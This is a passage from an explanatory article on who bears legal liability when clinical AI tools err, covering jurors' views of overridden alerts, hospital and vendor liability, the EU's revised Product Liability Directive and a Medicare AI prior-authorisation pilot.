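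These results could encourage bad habits in clinicians who worry about being sued, who have a reason to follow every flag, including false alarms, and can feel safer when the software flags nothing. Jurors see only the override that ended badly, not the hundreds that spared patients needless treatment, which may be why the error rates helped. But the participants read short scenarios without hearing opposing experts or a judge's instructions, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury.

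### Sharing the blame with hospitals and vendors

A patient can often sue the hospital as well as the doctor. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and many US states also hold them responsible for their own failures, such as unsafe systems. Mrs Dunn's lawyer could therefore argue that the hospital should have noticed the unmapped laboratory code, whatever the care manager did.

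Suing the vendor is harder. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product for liability purposes, and the vendor's contract may make the hospital pay for claims. Vendors can also argue that a trained professional was supposed to check the output, so the reviewer's signature can protect a vendor that knew much more than the reviewer about how the tool fails.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give European patients a clearer route to compensation. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

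Losing the model cards may make these disputes harder to settle in the United States. The American College of Physicians warned that less clarity about AI tools could increase liability costs. A hospital that can show what a vendor promised has a better chance of shifting some of the blame to the vendor, and a doctor who can show that the hospital tested the tool has a better defence for relying on it.

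Nonalgorithmic therefore advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes in their contracts and to keep records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. It cites a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. This means the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are known outside the programme only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

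Saved model inputs could also protect Mrs Dunn's care manager in court, by showing that the software never received the low haemoglobin result.
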